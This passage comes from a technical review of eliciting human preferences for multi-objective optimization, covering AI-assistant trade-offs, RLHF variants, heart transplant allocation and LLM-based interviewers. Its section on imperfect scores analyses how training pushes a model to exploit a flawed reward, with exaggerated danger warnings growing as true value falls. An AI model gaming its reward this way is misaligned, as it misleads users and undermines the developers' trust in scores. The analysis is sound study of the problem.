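Keeping the rewards separate isn't enough to find B, because many methods that train a set of policies still train each one on a weighted sum and so find only the supported options. *Learning a Policy from User Preferences* (Zeng, 2025), a master's thesis at Delft, describes alternatives that minimize the largest weighted distance from the ideal point, which can find policies like B.

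### Mixing policies

Suppose the assistant tosses a coin at the start of each conversation and follows A on heads and C on tails. Its average scores are (60, 60, 50), which dominate B's and match the targets, which no single policy could meet. The achievement function is 0 for this mix and −0.085 for B, so the computer would propose the mix.

But no user ever talks to the average. Someone with a question about medication gets either a full answer with too little caution or a refusal. Whether the mix is better than B depends on whether the decision maker values the average outcome or the outcome of each conversation:

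value of the average = V(E[f]), average value = E[V(f)].

The value function from the section on comparisons has diminishing returns. Each point of helpfulness or harm avoidance counts 2 up to a score of 55 and 1 after that, and each point of autonomy counts 1. This function gives the mix's average scores a value of 280 and B's a value of 270. But a conversation under A or C is worth 255, so the average value of the mix's conversations is also 255, and B is better if each of its conversations scores close to (55, 55, 50).

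A person could reasonably care about either. A safety officer who counts injuries across a million conversations cares about the total, which the average captures, while a user cares about their own conversation. Someone who wants the company to treat people alike may object to the coin toss even if both outcomes are acceptable. The analyst can find out what matters to the decision maker by asking whether they would replace B with the coin toss.

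The answer also determines how much it matters that weighted sums never find B. If only averages count and the company is willing to randomize, it loses nothing by missing B, though it still needs targets to set the proportions of the mix. If each conversation counts, B remains a serious candidate, and the developers need another scalarization to find it. They also need more data than a table of averages, because B's average of 55 could come from a mix of excellent and terrible conversations.

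An assistant that chooses its behavior based on the request, acting like A when the risk is low and like C when it is high, could score better than any random mix.

### Asking a person while the agent trains

Li and Guo (2024), in *Human-in-the-Loop Policy Optimization for Preference-Based Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, apply the interactive loop used in evolutionary search to reinforcement learning. Their method starts with a seeding stage that trains policies in parallel, each on a different weighted sum of the objectives, without input from the decision maker. It then alternates between asking the decision maker questions and further training.

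A 2026 version of *Human-in-the-Loop Policy Optimization for Preference-Based Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* describes a method in which people compare pairs of behaviours. On a simulated four-legged robot, the method found a way of running that was more natural, used less energy and matched human preferences better than those found by existing methods. The researchers also tested it against eight other algorithms on seven simulated robot tasks and on designing a system of small power grids. Li and Guo's *Supplementary Materials* (2024) list forward speed and energy consumption as the two objectives for several of the robots.

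This setting is well suited to asking people for their preferences. Anyone can watch two robots for a few seconds and say which one runs more like a dog, but comparing two AI assistants takes many conversations. The preference model also selects only among trade-offs between the measured objectives, so it can produce a natural gait only if some balance of those objectives results in one.

Zeng adapts the step-by-step improvement of E-NAUTILUS to reinforcement learning. After each round of training, the user picks a favourite policy, and the algorithm continues only with policies whose scores are all above

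zᵢ − δ√|zᵢ|,

where zᵢ is the favourite's score on objective i and δ sets how much slack to allow. If the decision maker picks B and δ is 1, a policy needs at least 47.6 on helpfulness and harm avoidance and 42.9 on autonomy. D falls short on the first two, so training stops developing policies like it, although the user can still go back to D later.

Zeng tested the method on a simulated car and a simulated running robot, with three artificial users who applied fixed weighted sums. When the user favoured one objective, the method reached the preferred policy faster than a search without questions, but it could get stuck on a policy that was only locally optimal. Users who apply weighted sums never prefer a compromise like B to every other option, so the tests did not include the people who would benefit most from another kind of question.

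Both methods assume that developers can already measure each objective. *LEMUR* (Adikari, Peng and colleagues, 2026) learns the rewards too. It fits a separate reward model to each teacher's pairwise comparisons, then trains a set of policies on different weightings of these models. This lets teachers judge what they know about. For example, ordinary operators can tell whether a robot has picked up an object, but only an expert can judge how stable the grip is. The company could likewise ask pharmacists about harm and users about helpfulness. In simulated robot tasks, LEMUR came closer than competing methods to matching an agent trained on the true rewards.

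The teachers in these tests, however, were programs with preset weights. Some questions also required a teacher to answer as if its weights were slightly different, so that the model could learn what each part of the reward contributes. *Preference-based Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2025) also relies on comparisons made under stated weights, and proves that a reward function that perfectly matches the teacher's answers leads to the best policy. A program can easily work out which of two behaviours it would prefer if speed counted for 70 percent, but a person who can't state their own weights will find it much harder to judge with somebody else's. *Eliciting User Preferences for Personalized Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning through Comparative Feedback* (Shao, Cohen and colleagues, 2023) infers a user's unknown weights from comparisons of whole policies, which are more natural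 to ask for.

### Changing the balance after training

Some agents take preference weights as an input, so a user can change the balance between objectives without retraining. *PCHC* (2026) trains a single such policy for a humanoid robot. The user's weights affect the objectives that can be traded off against each other, while a separate reward enforces the task's essential requirements. An assistant could treat honesty the same way, as a requirement that no setting can weaken.

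Harland and colleagues propose to make the adjustment automatic. Their system starts with a set of trained policies and picks a default for each new user. After each interaction, it observes the user's reaction, such as a facial expression or tone of voice, and estimates which objectives were out of balance. It then switches to a better policy or moves a small step along the Pareto front. One possible rule for updating the preference on objective i is

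Δᵢ = αᵢ × reaction × (observed score − ideal score) − τᵢ,

where αᵢ sets the size of the step and τᵢ is a threshold. Suppose the assistant follows C, the user's ideal is 60 on both helpfulness and harm avoidance, and the user reacts badly, which counts as −1. With αᵢ at 1 and no threshold, helpfulness goes up by 30 and harm avoidance goes down by 30, which is the right direction.

The proposal includes no experiments. Its rule also requires the user's ideal scores, which elicitation is supposed to find. A reference point stated by the user would supply them. Reactions alone are ambiguous. A user may frown because the assistant refused to answer, because it answered slowly or because the medical news was bad. If the system treats every frown at a warning as a request for fewer warnings, it will drift towards A for the people who most need C.

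Harland and colleagues acknowledge that corrections come only after the assistant has behaved badly, so users may also need explanations and a remedy for any harm. They also note that automatic adjustment could hide problems, and that users change their own behaviour as they get to know the system. They argue that some correction after the fact is unavoidable, since no system can know a new user's preferences perfectly in advance. This is convincing, but asking the user a question can also correct a system, and the user then knows that something is about to change.

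### Weights and targets in language models

For language models, the direct approach is to run RLHF once for every set of weights. Lee, Cho and Park (2026), in *Which Preferences to Train On?*, needed 102 hours of processor time to do this for eleven weightings of helpfulness and harmlessness. A cheaper method, Rewarded Soups, trains one model per objective and averages their parameters:

θ(w) = w₁θ₁ + … + wₖθₖ.

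This took 19 hours. The merged model handles every conversation itself, whereas a coin toss would assign each conversation to one of the original models. Merging a model like A with one like C might produce something like B, but it could also produce something worse, because no step in the training tests how the averaged model behaves.

A *weight-conditioned* model takes the weights as part of its prompt. Lee and colleagues put an instruction such as "Be 80% harmless, 20% helpful" before the user's request and reward the model according to those weights. In one example, a user asks which animals they can hunt for fun. With all the weight on helpfulness, the model lists animals. With equal weights, it also adds a reminder about licences and local laws. With all the weight on harmlessness, it refuses. These answers closely resemble policies A, B and C. They show that a model trained on weighted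 sums can learn compromises when its options form a smoother front than a table of four policies.

Other methods use target levels. Rewards-in-Context writes a desired score for each objective into the prompt, much as a decision maker states a reference point. But it usually calculates these targets from weights, and *ParetoHqD* (Gu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) points out a flaw in the conversion. With two objectives, any weight above one half is converted to the maximum score, so weights of 0.6 and 0.9 give the more important objective the same target.

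The Multi-Human-Value Alignment Palette, from 2024, was an early method that took target levels directly. The user sets a minimum average score cᵢ for each value, and the method looks for the model that meets these levels while staying as close as possible to the original model:

minimize the distance from the original model, subject to E[rᵢ] ≥ cᵢ for every i.

It also reports whether the targets are achievable, which a decision maker needs to know before revising them. But the constraints apply to averages, so a model could satisfy them by answering some users recklessly and refusing to answer others.

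Gu and colleagues represent a preference as a direction instead. They draw a line from the ideal point towards a compromise point whose coordinates are

worst scoreᵢ + wᵢ × (best scoreᵢ − worst scoreᵢ),

and train the model on good answers that lie close to the line. With equal weights on the company's three objectives, the line passes about 15 points from B, 30 from D and 46 from A and C, so B is the best match. When Gu and colleagues built a dataset whose front curved inwards, weighted sums selected no training examples from that part of it, while directions did.

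They also report that their models gave broken answers (very short or repeating a phrase) 7 percent of the time, compared with 31 to 50 percent for four of the five competing methods. They blame weighted sums for these failures, but when they kept weighted sums and trained on a small set of high-scoring answers, the rate was also about 7 percent. The small training set therefore seems to explain most of the improvement, and the directions mainly help to cover the front.

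### Which trade-offs should a model practise?

A weight-conditioned model has to practise on some set of weights. Lee and colleagues found that the best choice depends on the objectives. Practising mostly on balanced weights worked well for harmlessness and helpfulness but badly for humour and helpfulness. Their method, MAESTRO, therefore lets an adversary choose:

maximize over models, minimize over distributions p: E over w drawn from p of [w · J(model, w)].

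After each batch of answers, the adversary shifts the distribution towards weights on which the model scores poorly, and the model then trains on those weights. With up to three objectives, MAESTRO produced the best front on most tasks and took only 9 hours in the comparison of running times.

The adversary looks for low scores, though, and a low score doesn't always mean that the model needs more training. With equal weights, the best of the company's four policies scores 56.7, whereas with all the weight on one objective the best scores 90. An adversary would keep returning to balanced weights even if the assistant already did as well as possible there. Looking for maximum regret, the largest gap between the assistant's score and that of the best available option, would avoid this. Elicitation could also help by showing which weights people hold. If the decision maker's answers have ruled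 out most of the triangle of weights, there is little reason to train the model on the excluded weights.

A model's answers may also fail to reflect the weights it receives. *Multi-Objective Exploration and Preference Optimization via Mutual Information* (Xie, Ban and colleagues, 2026) reports that an earlier method gave similarly scored answers under quite different weights. The paper's method, MI-EPO, generates two answers under one set of weights and uses reward models to judge which is better on each objective. Training makes the better answer on each objective more likely, in proportion to that objective's weight. It also makes the same answers less likely under a different, randomly drawn set of weights, so that the weights can be recognized from the answer.

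On a safety task, this raised the hypervolume of the front from 1.54 to 2.70 and halved the spread of scores under the same weights. The gains were smaller on an assistant task with two objectives, where hypervolume rose from 1.68 to 1.98. The method rewards differences between answers even when the objectives don't conflict, so developers would want to check that ordinary factual answers, such as the capital of France, stay the same at every setting.

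*EvoPref* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026) uses an evolutionary algorithm to search for many models at once. The algorithm maintains a population of 32 *adapters*, each a small set of extra parameters added to a language model that otherwise stays fixed. In each of 50 generations, it scores every adapter on helpfulness, harmlessness and honesty, selects the better ones with NSGA-II, and varies them by adding random noise or blending two adapters. An archive divides the space of scores into 1,000 cells and keeps one good adapter per cell.

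The final archives held 187 adapters on average. About a third favoured helpfulness, somewhat fewer favoured safety, and the rest were balanced. EvoPref's coverage, the share of 50 prompt groups on which it exceeded 60 percent accuracy, was 82.5 percent, compared with 70 percent for the best conventional training method and 78 percent for the best competing evolutionary algorithm. Its lead in overall quality on a standard benchmark was small, at 75.5 percent against 75.0 percent. Without the archive, coverage fell to 71 percent, which supports the earlier advice to keep options outside the favoured region.

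The decision maker still has to choose from an archive of 187 assistants, and an interactive method such as E-NAUTILUS could help. Guo and colleagues leave human feedback during the search to future work.

In all four language-model studies, researchers or their software either chose the weights or covered the Pareto front without using weights, and automated scorers judged the answers during training. Nobody stated targets or exchange rates, looked at the resulting answers and then revised the request. The online workers who set bounds for AI-generated magazine covers came closer to this, but they chose among finished images. The language models were also small, with 7 or 8 billion parameters.

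Such a session now poses only modest technical difficulty. A decision maker could ask a weight-conditioned model to put more weight on autonomy, read a dozen sample answers a minute later and adjust the request, without retraining the model between rounds. Before relying on the result, the analyst would need to check that the model responds reliably to the settings and that the sample answers are typical of what other users will get.

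### Optimizing against imperfect scores

Each of these methods pushes a model towards high scores, and the scores only approximate what people value. The harder the push, the more it matters where the two differ. In standard RLHF, developers maximize the average score minus a penalty for moving away from the original model. The best solution under this rule changes the share of each answer y according to

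new share ∝ original share × e^(s × score(y)),

where s measures how hard the training pushes. Gans analyses RLHF in this form and finds that it can amplify errors in the reward.

Suppose 79 percent of the original model's answers are bland, 20 percent are helpful and 1 percent exaggerate dangers. The bland answers score 0, the helpful ones 2 and the exaggerated ones 3, because the scorer treats exaggeration as caution. Their true values to the decision maker, who cares about honesty, are 0, 2 and −5.

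| Strength s | Share that exaggerates | Average score | Average true value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 0.43 | 0.35 |
| 1 | 8% | 1.44 | 0.79 |
| 2 | 26% | 2.16 | 0.11 |
| 3 | 50% | 2.49 | −1.50 |

As training continues, the assistant improves at first and then gets worse, even though its score keeps rising. Perfectly elicited weights would not prevent this, because the error is in the scorer.

Lee and colleagues found a sign of this problem when they regraded several methods' existing answers with reward models not used in training. Rewards-in-Context had done well under the original reward models but did very poorly under the new ones, while MAESTRO stayed ahead. EvoPref's safety results are harder to interpret, because the same program that selected adapters for harmlessness also graded the final safety test. The final honesty test of 817 questions also included the 100 used to measure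 honesty during the search.

Wierzbicki wanted the computer to keep improving the scores after it had met the targets, which is sensible when the scores are accurate. When a scorer has flaws, stopping at the target, as the Palette does, limits how far the model can exploit them. In the table, a target of 1.44 would stop the training at a strength of 1, where the true value is the highest of the four. A target of 2.49 would lead to the worst result, so the target has to be based on answers that people have read and approved.

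The decision maker should therefore see actual answers at every round, including some of the highest-scoring ones, where exaggeration would be most common. At a strength of 2, about a quarter of the answers exaggerate, so a sample of ten would include at least one exaggerated answer about 95 percent of the time.

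## A complete case: heart transplant allocation

*Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation* is one of the few studies that both ask people about their values and compute a policy from the answers. In it, Itai Zilberstein and colleagues look for a better way to allocate donor hearts in the United States. The current rules for adults sort possible recipients of each heart into 68 tiers by medical urgency, blood type and distance. Within a tier, whoever has waited longest comes first.

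### Asking about patients or about results

The Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN), which writes these rules, has been planning to replace the tiers with a points score, as it did for lungs in 2023. It used the analytic hierarchy process to find out how much each factor should count. *Continuous Distribution of Hearts Update, Summer 2024* (Messick, 2024) reports the results for hearts. The 702 respondents compared two kinds of patient at a time, such as a highly urgent one and a very nearby one, and said which should have priority, all else being equal, and how strongly they preferred it. Medical urgency received 37.4 percent of the weight, being a child 23.7 percent, having once donated an organ 14.1 percent, good prospects after the transplant 6.2 percent and being nearby 3.2 percent.

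Zilberstein and colleagues object that such questions confuse means with ends. The weight on being nearby is a setting in the allocation rule, and hardly anyone can work out how a weight of 3.2 percent would affect survival or waiting times. OPTN's heart committee ran into this problem when some members thought that making allocation more efficient might require a higher weight on nearness than the public had given it. How much people value efficiency is different from the weight on nearness needed to achieve it. The questions also leave out amounts, so respondents have to guess how urgent and how nearby the two patients are.

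The researchers therefore ask people which results they want from the whole system, and let a computer look for the rule that delivers them. This differs less from OPTN's approach than it may appear, because OPTN's committee treats the public's weights as one input, to be followed by optimization and simulation. In May 2025, the committee was planning to simulate what would happen if waiting time had no weight, according to a meeting summary (OPTN, 2025).

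### Six objectives on a screen

Each question in the study shows two imaginary sets of results, like these:

| Objective | Option A | Option B |
|---|---|---|
| Average years of life gained per donor heart, compared with staying on the waiting list | 9.7 | 10.4 |
| Patients without a transplant who survive a year after joining the list | 53.5% | 67.4% |
| Patients who receive a heart within a year | 77.1% | 75.2% |
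| Transplant rate for patients from disadvantaged communities | 62.6% | 57.2% |
| Transplant rate for patients who are biologically hard to match | 26.0% | 26.8% |
| Average distance a heart travels | 854 miles | 805 miles |

The screen also shows the rates as yearly totals. Option B would mean 692 fewer deaths a year but 55 fewer transplants for disadvantaged patients. Participants can choose A, B or "too close to call", and may explain their choice in writing.

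### How the algorithm finds the weights

The algorithm assumes that a person's utility is a weighted sum of the six objectives. Its first phase uses cutting planes for up to 30 questions. Each question compares two options that differ in the direction where the weights are most uncertain. If the region of weights that fit the answers becomes small enough, the questions end there.

Cutting planes can stall before reaching the required precision, and nobody can say in advance how many questions they will need. The second phase, *iterative sieving*, comes with a limit on the expected number. It relies on a geometric fact. If the squares of an option's scores always add up to 1, and the weights are on the same scale, a person's favourite option has exactly the same numbers as their weights. With two objectives and weights of (0.6, 0.8), the option (0.6, 0.8) scores 0.36 + 0.64 = 1, while (0.8,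 0.6) scores 0.96 and (1, 0) scores only 0.6. Finding the favourite therefore reveals the weights. The computer starts with a grid of millions of options and repeats three steps until few remain:

1. Draw a small random sample of the remaining options and add the current favourite.
2. Have the person sort the sample by comparing pairs.
3. Discard every option that cannot beat the new favourite under any weights that fit the answers.

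The third step spares the person most of the comparisons. Someone who prefers (0.6, 0.8) to (0.8, 0.6) must put more weight on the second objective, so the computer can discard (1, 0) without showing it to them.

For d objectives, the method finds weights within a distance ε of the true ones, and the expected number of questions is at most of the order of

d² log²(1/ε) log(d log(1/ε)),

plus the questions in the first phase. The guarantee requires that utility really is linear and that every answer is correct. In simulations with six objectives, random pairs had not reached the required precision after 250 questions, while the two-phase method did so with fewer questions than either phase alone. The method of Ge and colleagues was about as quick, but when answers contained errors, the two-phase method's estimates were 30 percent closer to the true weights.

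The researchers justify the linear assumption with a proof about what can happen without it. If we know only that two people prefer more of each objective to less, finding the best result for them can take a number of questions that grows exponentially with the number of objectives. The proof uses hypothetical people who are satisfied only by certain combinations of half the objectives, where learning about one combination reveals nothing about the others. With twenty objectives, there are 184,756 possible combinations of ten.

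But six objectives have only 20, and many models are more flexible than a weighted sum without allowing completely arbitrary preferences. An additive function with diminishing returns, like the one that explained why someone might prefer policy B to both A and C, needs only a few numbers per objective. The proof is a good reason to assume some structure, but it doesn't show that the structure has to be linear.

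### What forty questions revealed

Twenty-six people completed the study. They answered an average of 39.8 questions (range 17 to 74), then ten more about random pairs, which the researchers used only to test the fitted weights. The weights agreed exactly with 75.8 percent of these ten-question test answers, or 80 percent excluding "too close to call". This is a respectable result for a method that asks people only to compare options, not to name an exchange rate.

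Agreement rises to 93.6 percent of clear preferences if an answer also counts as correct when the model rates the chosen option up to 0.1 below the other. This allowance is generous, because the current and optimized policies differ by only 0.133. If people had linear utilities and answered without error, the guarantee of 0.05 would have made agreement at this tolerance 100 percent. The remaining 6.4 percent therefore reflect either mistakes or preferences that no weighted sum can express. The study reports no repeated questions, so the two can't be distinguished.

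Thirteen participants had explained their answers in writing. To look for preferences that the linear model had missed, the researchers gave language models these participants' earlier answers and explanations. The linear model predicted 82.3 percent of the same people's held-out answers. The language models predicted 65 to 73 percent without the linear model's prediction and at most 79.2 percent with it. The explanations did not help, but the best language model was only four answers behind out of 130, and two of the three models tested were small. This result is no reason to abandon the weighted sum, though it is only weak evidence that people's values are linear.

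### From weights to a policy

The researchers averaged the 26 sets of weights and used the result as the goal for a new allocation policy. A program worked out the best allocation for January to March 2019 with full knowledge of which donors and patients would appear. A neural network then learned to imitate the program's decisions without that knowledge, by adding a correction to each patient's predicted gain in life years. The researchers tested this policy in a simulation of the rest of 2019 and compared it with the current rules, a "greedy" policy that always picks the patient with the largest predicted gain, and the best allocation possible in hindsight.

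| | Mean weight | Current | Greedy | Optimized | Hindsight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Life years gained per heart | 0.37 | 4.53 | 10.21 | 10.10 | 10.06 |
| One-year survival on the waiting list | 0.28 | 87.3% | 87.4% | 87.4% | 87.6% |
| Transplant within a year | 0.12 | 45.4% | 47.8% | 47.5% | 50.3% |
| Transplant rate, disadvantaged communities | 0.09 | 58.8% | 60.8% | 66.2% | 67.3% |
| Transplant rate, hard to match | 0.10 | 58.5% | 56.2% | 59.5% | 60.0% |
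| Miles per heart | 0.04 | 610 | 745 | 731 | 322 |
| Utility | | 0.308 | 0.430 | 0.441 | 0.466 |
| Share of hindsight utility | | 0.66 | 0.92 | 0.95 | 1.00 |

The optimized policy beats the current one on five objectives and loses only on distance, which rises by a fifth.

The shares in the last row partly depend on where each scale starts. Survival on the waiting list is nearly the same under all four policies, yet it adds about 0.21 to each one's utility because its scale starts at 50 percent. If the scale started at 87.3 percent, with each point worth as much as before, the current policy's share would be 0.39 and the optimized policy's 0.90. The optimized policy achieves 84 percent of the possible improvement over the current policy, and the greedy policy achieves 77 percent. These percentages don't depend on where the scales start.

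### How much did the questions contribute?

The greedy policy achieves most of the gain without using any elicited weights. With the study's weights and scales, about nine tenths of the optimized policy's advantage over the current rules comes from life years alone. The case against the current rules also hardly depends on the weights. If the other five weights kept their proportions, the current rules would score higher only if distance had more than half of the total weight.

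Elicitation matters more in the choice between the greedy and optimized policies. The optimized policy yields about a tenth of a life year less per heart, but it raises the transplant rate by 5.4 points for disadvantaged communities and 3.3 points for patients who are hard to match. Under the mean weights, a life year is worth about 14 points on the rate for disadvantaged communities, so the trade is a clear improvement. But the study does not report asking participants whether they would make it.

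Participants often saw options far from anything the simulated policies could deliver. The two options on the example screen differ by nearly 14 percentage points in waiting-list survival, whereas the four simulated policies differ by 0.3 points, or about 15 deaths a year using the screen's conversion. Waiting-list survival therefore has almost no influence on the choice of policy, even though it has the second-largest weight. The researchers deliberately allowed unattainable options so that the weights would remain usable when the supply of donors or medical practice changes. This works if a point of survival is worth as much at 87 percent as at 53 percent. Interactive optimization usually shows attainable options, from which participants would have learned that the policies differ mainly in life years, fairness and distance.

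The large gain in life years also depends on predictions from a statistical model fitted to patient records. The simulation uses this model to estimate life years, and the greedy and optimized policies choose patients by their predicted gain. If the policies and the simulation use the same estimates, as the study's description suggests, the policies will favour patients whose gain the model overestimates, and the simulation will count those overestimates as life years gained.

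Simulation errors can affect patients, as happened in lung allocation. OPTN's *Early Lung Monitoring Report Shows Increase in Transplants* notes that the simulations behind the new lung score did not screen out incompatible blood types. Transplants for people with blood type O fell from 308 in the period before the score took effect to 276 in the period after. OPTN changed the points for blood type in September 2023 (Lyden 2025, *Impact of the lung allocation system score modification by blood type*).

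### Whose weights, and what they left out

The researchers recruited participants from academic communities. Fourteen of the 26 had doctorates and 16 were 35 or younger, but the researchers do not report whether any were patients or transplant doctors. Another 22 people quit after about eight questions on average, and the researchers excluded them. If those who quit found the trade-offs hardest or refused to make them, excluding them makes the linear model look better.

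OPTN's exercise included 138 patients or caregivers and 396 transplant professionals. They gave good prospects after a transplant only 6.2 percent of the weight, while the academics gave the most weight to life years gained. The two groups answered different questions, so this doesn't show that either was wrong. In several of the public comments that OPTN (2024) published on its results, people asked for survival after the transplant to count for more.

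Averaging also hides disagreement within the small sample. The weight on hard-to-match patients has a mean of 0.10 but a standard deviation of 0.16, so at least one participant must have given this objective about a third of the total weight. Optimizing for the average weights maximizes the group's total utility when everyone's weights are on the same scale, but other ways of combining the weights could lead to a different policy.

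The low weight on distance may reflect an objective missing from the list. After the new lung score took effect, the median distance between donor and recipient hospitals rose from 193 to 344 nautical miles. According to OPTN's *Update on Lung Continuous Distribution Policy*, a preliminary analysis linked the new score to a rise in lungs going to patients out of the official order. OPTN's board responded with an emergency increase in the weight on efficient placement, from 10 to 15 percent. Directors of lung transplant programmes in California and Washington objected that this would reduce access for their patients. People may care little about distance itself but still care whether hospitals follow the official order, which none of the six objectives measures.

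OPTN has not yet adopted a points score for hearts. By July 2025, the federal agency that oversees OPTN had told it to pause the work, and members of OPTN's heart committee worried about the effect on patient safety, according to the committee's summary from that month. In September, the committee's chair expected the pause to last up to about a year, according to OPTN. Zilberstein and colleagues still described such a score as under consideration in October 2026.

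No one seems to have independently replicated the heart study or published a reply to it yet. As a check, the researchers could show the participants unlabeled results from the current, greedy and optimized policies and ask which they would choose.

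## Using a language model as the interviewer

Targets, weights and exchange rates are numbers, but people usually describe what they want in sentences. *Let's Have a Conversation* (Drossman, Jacquillat and Martin, 2026) gives the example of San Francisco parents with a say in when schools start. A parent thinks "my kid's school shouldn't start before 8:30", not about how much weight to put on transport costs. A language model could turn that sentence into a limit, pass it to the optimization software and explain the result in plain words.

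People also leave a lot out when they describe their preferences in sentences. Drossman and colleagues had language models play parents, principals and administrators, each with its own utility function, in nearly 3,500 conversations about start times for ten schools. The conversations led to the best schedule 65 percent of the time. A single exchange did so 17 percent of the time, even when the simulated person tried to say everything relevant at the start. Much of the benefit therefore seems to come from letting the person react to a proposal, as in any interactive method.

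### How ParetoChat turns words into numbers

ParetoChat, which Ceyhan presented in October 2026, puts a language model between the decision maker and an ordinary solver. Each round has five steps:

1. The decision maker types a message, such as "This is too expensive, try something faster."
2. The language model works out whether the message is feedback on the last option, a request for a new one, or both.
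3. It translates the request into a scalarization that the solver supports, with weights, priorities, target levels or bounds. It can look up earlier requests and results to do this.
4. The solver finds the best option under that formula. If the option has come up before, the language model adjusts the formula and the solver tries again, up to three times.
5. The language model reports the scores and explains how it interpreted the request. The decision maker can then save the option, criticize it or ask for another.

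The solver calculates the scores, so the language model doesn't have to make them up. Drossman and colleagues found that general-purpose chatbots sometimes listed schedules without using a solver, or wrote code with errors that went unnoticed.

The translation in step 3 is harder to get right. Suppose the decision maker is looking at policy B and types, "Give users a bit more say, without losing much help or safety." One reasonable translation is the reference point (50, 50, 60). The achievement function then selects D, whose largest shortfall is a sixth of the range, compared with a quarter for B and a third for A and C. But D scores 15 points lower than B on both helpfulness and harm avoidance, which the decision maker may well consider a big loss. If the language model had translated "a bit more" as 55 instead of 60, the solver would have returned B.

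ParetoChat can misinterpret even a simple word like "balanced". In Ceyhan's sample conversation, it translates a request for a balanced solution into a weighted sum with equal weights. For the company, equal weights put B last, although B is the most balanced of the four policies. A request for something between A and C would work if the solver accepts bounds, because ParetoChat would limit the search to scores between theirs, and only B has such scores. Without bounds, ParetoChat would average the weights that led to A and C, which would fail because no weighted sum can select B.

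### Tests with a simulated decision maker

Ceyhan compared ParetoChat with the DESDEO versions of the reference point method and NIMBUS. DESDEO is an open-source package. Most of the test problems were knapsack problems, where the task is to choose items under a weight limit when each item contributes differently to two, three or four objectives. The others were set-partitioning problems, where the task is to choose groups so that every element belongs to exactly one group, while minimizing two objectives.

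The decision maker was itself a language model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, with a hidden value function. It could learn an option's value only after the software had proposed that option, and it could make up to 15 requests. The table shows averages over 30 runs in which the value function was a weighted sum. The gap is how far the final choice fell short of the best option, as a percentage of the difference in value between the best and worst Pareto optimal options.

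| Problem | Pareto optimal options | ParetoChat | Reference point method | NIMBUS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knapsack, two objectives | 162 | 5.3 seen, gap 0.84% | 13.3 seen, gap 2.82% | 14.0 seen, gap 0.96% |
| Knapsack, three objectives | 4,928 | 6.1 seen, gap 4.15% | 18.1 seen, gap 1.60% | 17.8 seen, gap 6.36% |
| Knapsack, four objectives | 2,155 | 5.6 seen, gap 6.46% | 19.5 seen, gap 1.58% | 14.8 seen, gap 6.18% |
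| Set partitioning, two objectives | 62 | 5.6 seen, gap 0.43% | 9.5 seen, gap 0.35% | 10.5 seen, gap 0.25% |

ParetoChat led to the best option in 41 of the 120 runs, NIMBUS in 42 and the reference point method in 47. Under a curved value function that penalized large shortfalls more heavily, ParetoChat did worst on every problem, with gaps of 0.7 to 3.4 percent, while the reference point method's gaps were at most 1.2 percent. When Ceyhan instructed the simulated decision maker to continue longer, for at least 15 rounds, it saw about 11 options, and the gaps under the weighted sum fell to 1.7 percent with three objectives and 3.6 percent with four.

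ParetoChat's decision maker saw fewer options mainly because ParetoChat proposes one at a time, while the other two methods can return several. All three methods took about the same number of requests, six to eight. The comparison also doesn't test the main reason for using ordinary language, which is that people find it hard to state numbers. The simulated decision maker could write target levels whenever a method required them, and it received an exact score for every proposal. It also ran on the same language model as ParetoChat, so misunderstandings may have been less common than they would be with a person.

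Ceyhan also used ParetoChat on two historical snapshots of Just Eat Takeaway's courier assignments. The objectives were to minimize delivery delay, pickup delay and the time couriers spend travelling to pickups. In the first snapshot, which had 349 orders and 284 couriers, the requests worked well. The user looked at the two extremes and asked for a plan in between. Compared with the plan with the least delivery delay, the new plan saved 52 minutes of travel and added 33 minutes of delay.

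In the second case, with 449 orders, the user asked for the lowest delivery delay. ParetoChat gave delivery delay 80 percent of the weight and returned a plan with a delay of 288 minutes. The user asked what the minimum was, and ParetoChat returned the same plan with the same weights. When the user asked again, it raised the weight to 90 percent, which reduced the delay to 285 minutes. ParetoChat gave delivery delay absolute priority only when the user asked for the lexicographic method by name. The delivery delay was again 285 minutes, but the pickup delay was higher than before. The misunderstanding made little difference in the end, but a manager who had never heard of lexicographic priority could not have corrected it this way.

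### Asking, interpreting or choosing

Other systems use the language model differently. PEBOL, which Austin, Korikov and colleagues (2024) describe in *Bayesian Optimization with LLM-Based Acquisition Functions for Natural Language Preference Elicitation*, uses it to ask yes-or-no questions and keeps a separate record of what the answers imply. The record for each option consists of two numbers, α and β, which both start at 1. After each answer, a smaller language model estimates the probability w that the option's description fits what the person said, and the program updates

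α ← α + w, β ← β + (1 − w), estimated value = α / (α + β).

Suppose the decision maker says yes when asked whether users should make their own decisions, and w is 0.9 for D and 0.2 for C. D's estimated value rises from 0.5 to 0.63, and C's falls to 0.4. The next question is about a quality of an option that looks promising or is still uncertain, which keeps the questions from staying on one topic.

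Austin and colleagues tested PEBOL on simulated users who each wanted one particular item out of 100. The score was one divided by the item's rank in the recommendations, or 0 if it was not in the top ten. After ten questions about restaurants, PEBOL averaged 0.27, compared with 0.12 for a chatbot using the same language model and 0.17 for one using a newer model. With recipes, PEBOL averaged 0.17 and the chatbot using the newer model averaged 0.16. Asking about one quality at a time suits a search for a restaurant but reveals little about trade-offs, because most people would say they want helpfulness, safety and autonomy.

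*LILO* (Kobalczyk, Lin and colleagues, 2025) lets the person comment in their own words. A language model uses all the comments so far to judge which option the person would prefer in each of up to 64 pairs. A Gaussian process learns from these judgements and helps choose which options to test next. In the early rounds of the simulations, one comment per round could do better than 8 to 16 error-free comparisons, because a remark such as "autonomy above 70 makes no difference to me" applies to many pairs at once. The advantage faded in later rounds. The comments were also unusually well informed, since they came from a language model that had a description of its own value function, and a person who could describe their values that well would have less need of an interviewer.

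LISTEN goes further and chooses on the person's behalf. The person describes their priorities once, and the language model either revises a set of weights after seeing which option those weights select, or runs a tournament among small batches of options. Jovine, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *LISTEN to Your Preferences*, tested it on flights, headphones and university exam timetables. For each task, someone with relevant experience wrote down their wishes and ranked the best options. Both versions generally chose better than a language model that ranked all the options at once. The version with weights struggled when the wishes included firm limits, such as a strict budget for headphones, and improved once the researchers removed those limits.

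Four other people worked from the same written wishes, and many of their first choices were not on the original person's list. This is a small sample, but if people can interpret the same wishes so differently, a better language model will not remove the ambiguity. Someone has to ask the writer what they meant, especially if the model will later represent them in a group discussion.

### Interviews with real people

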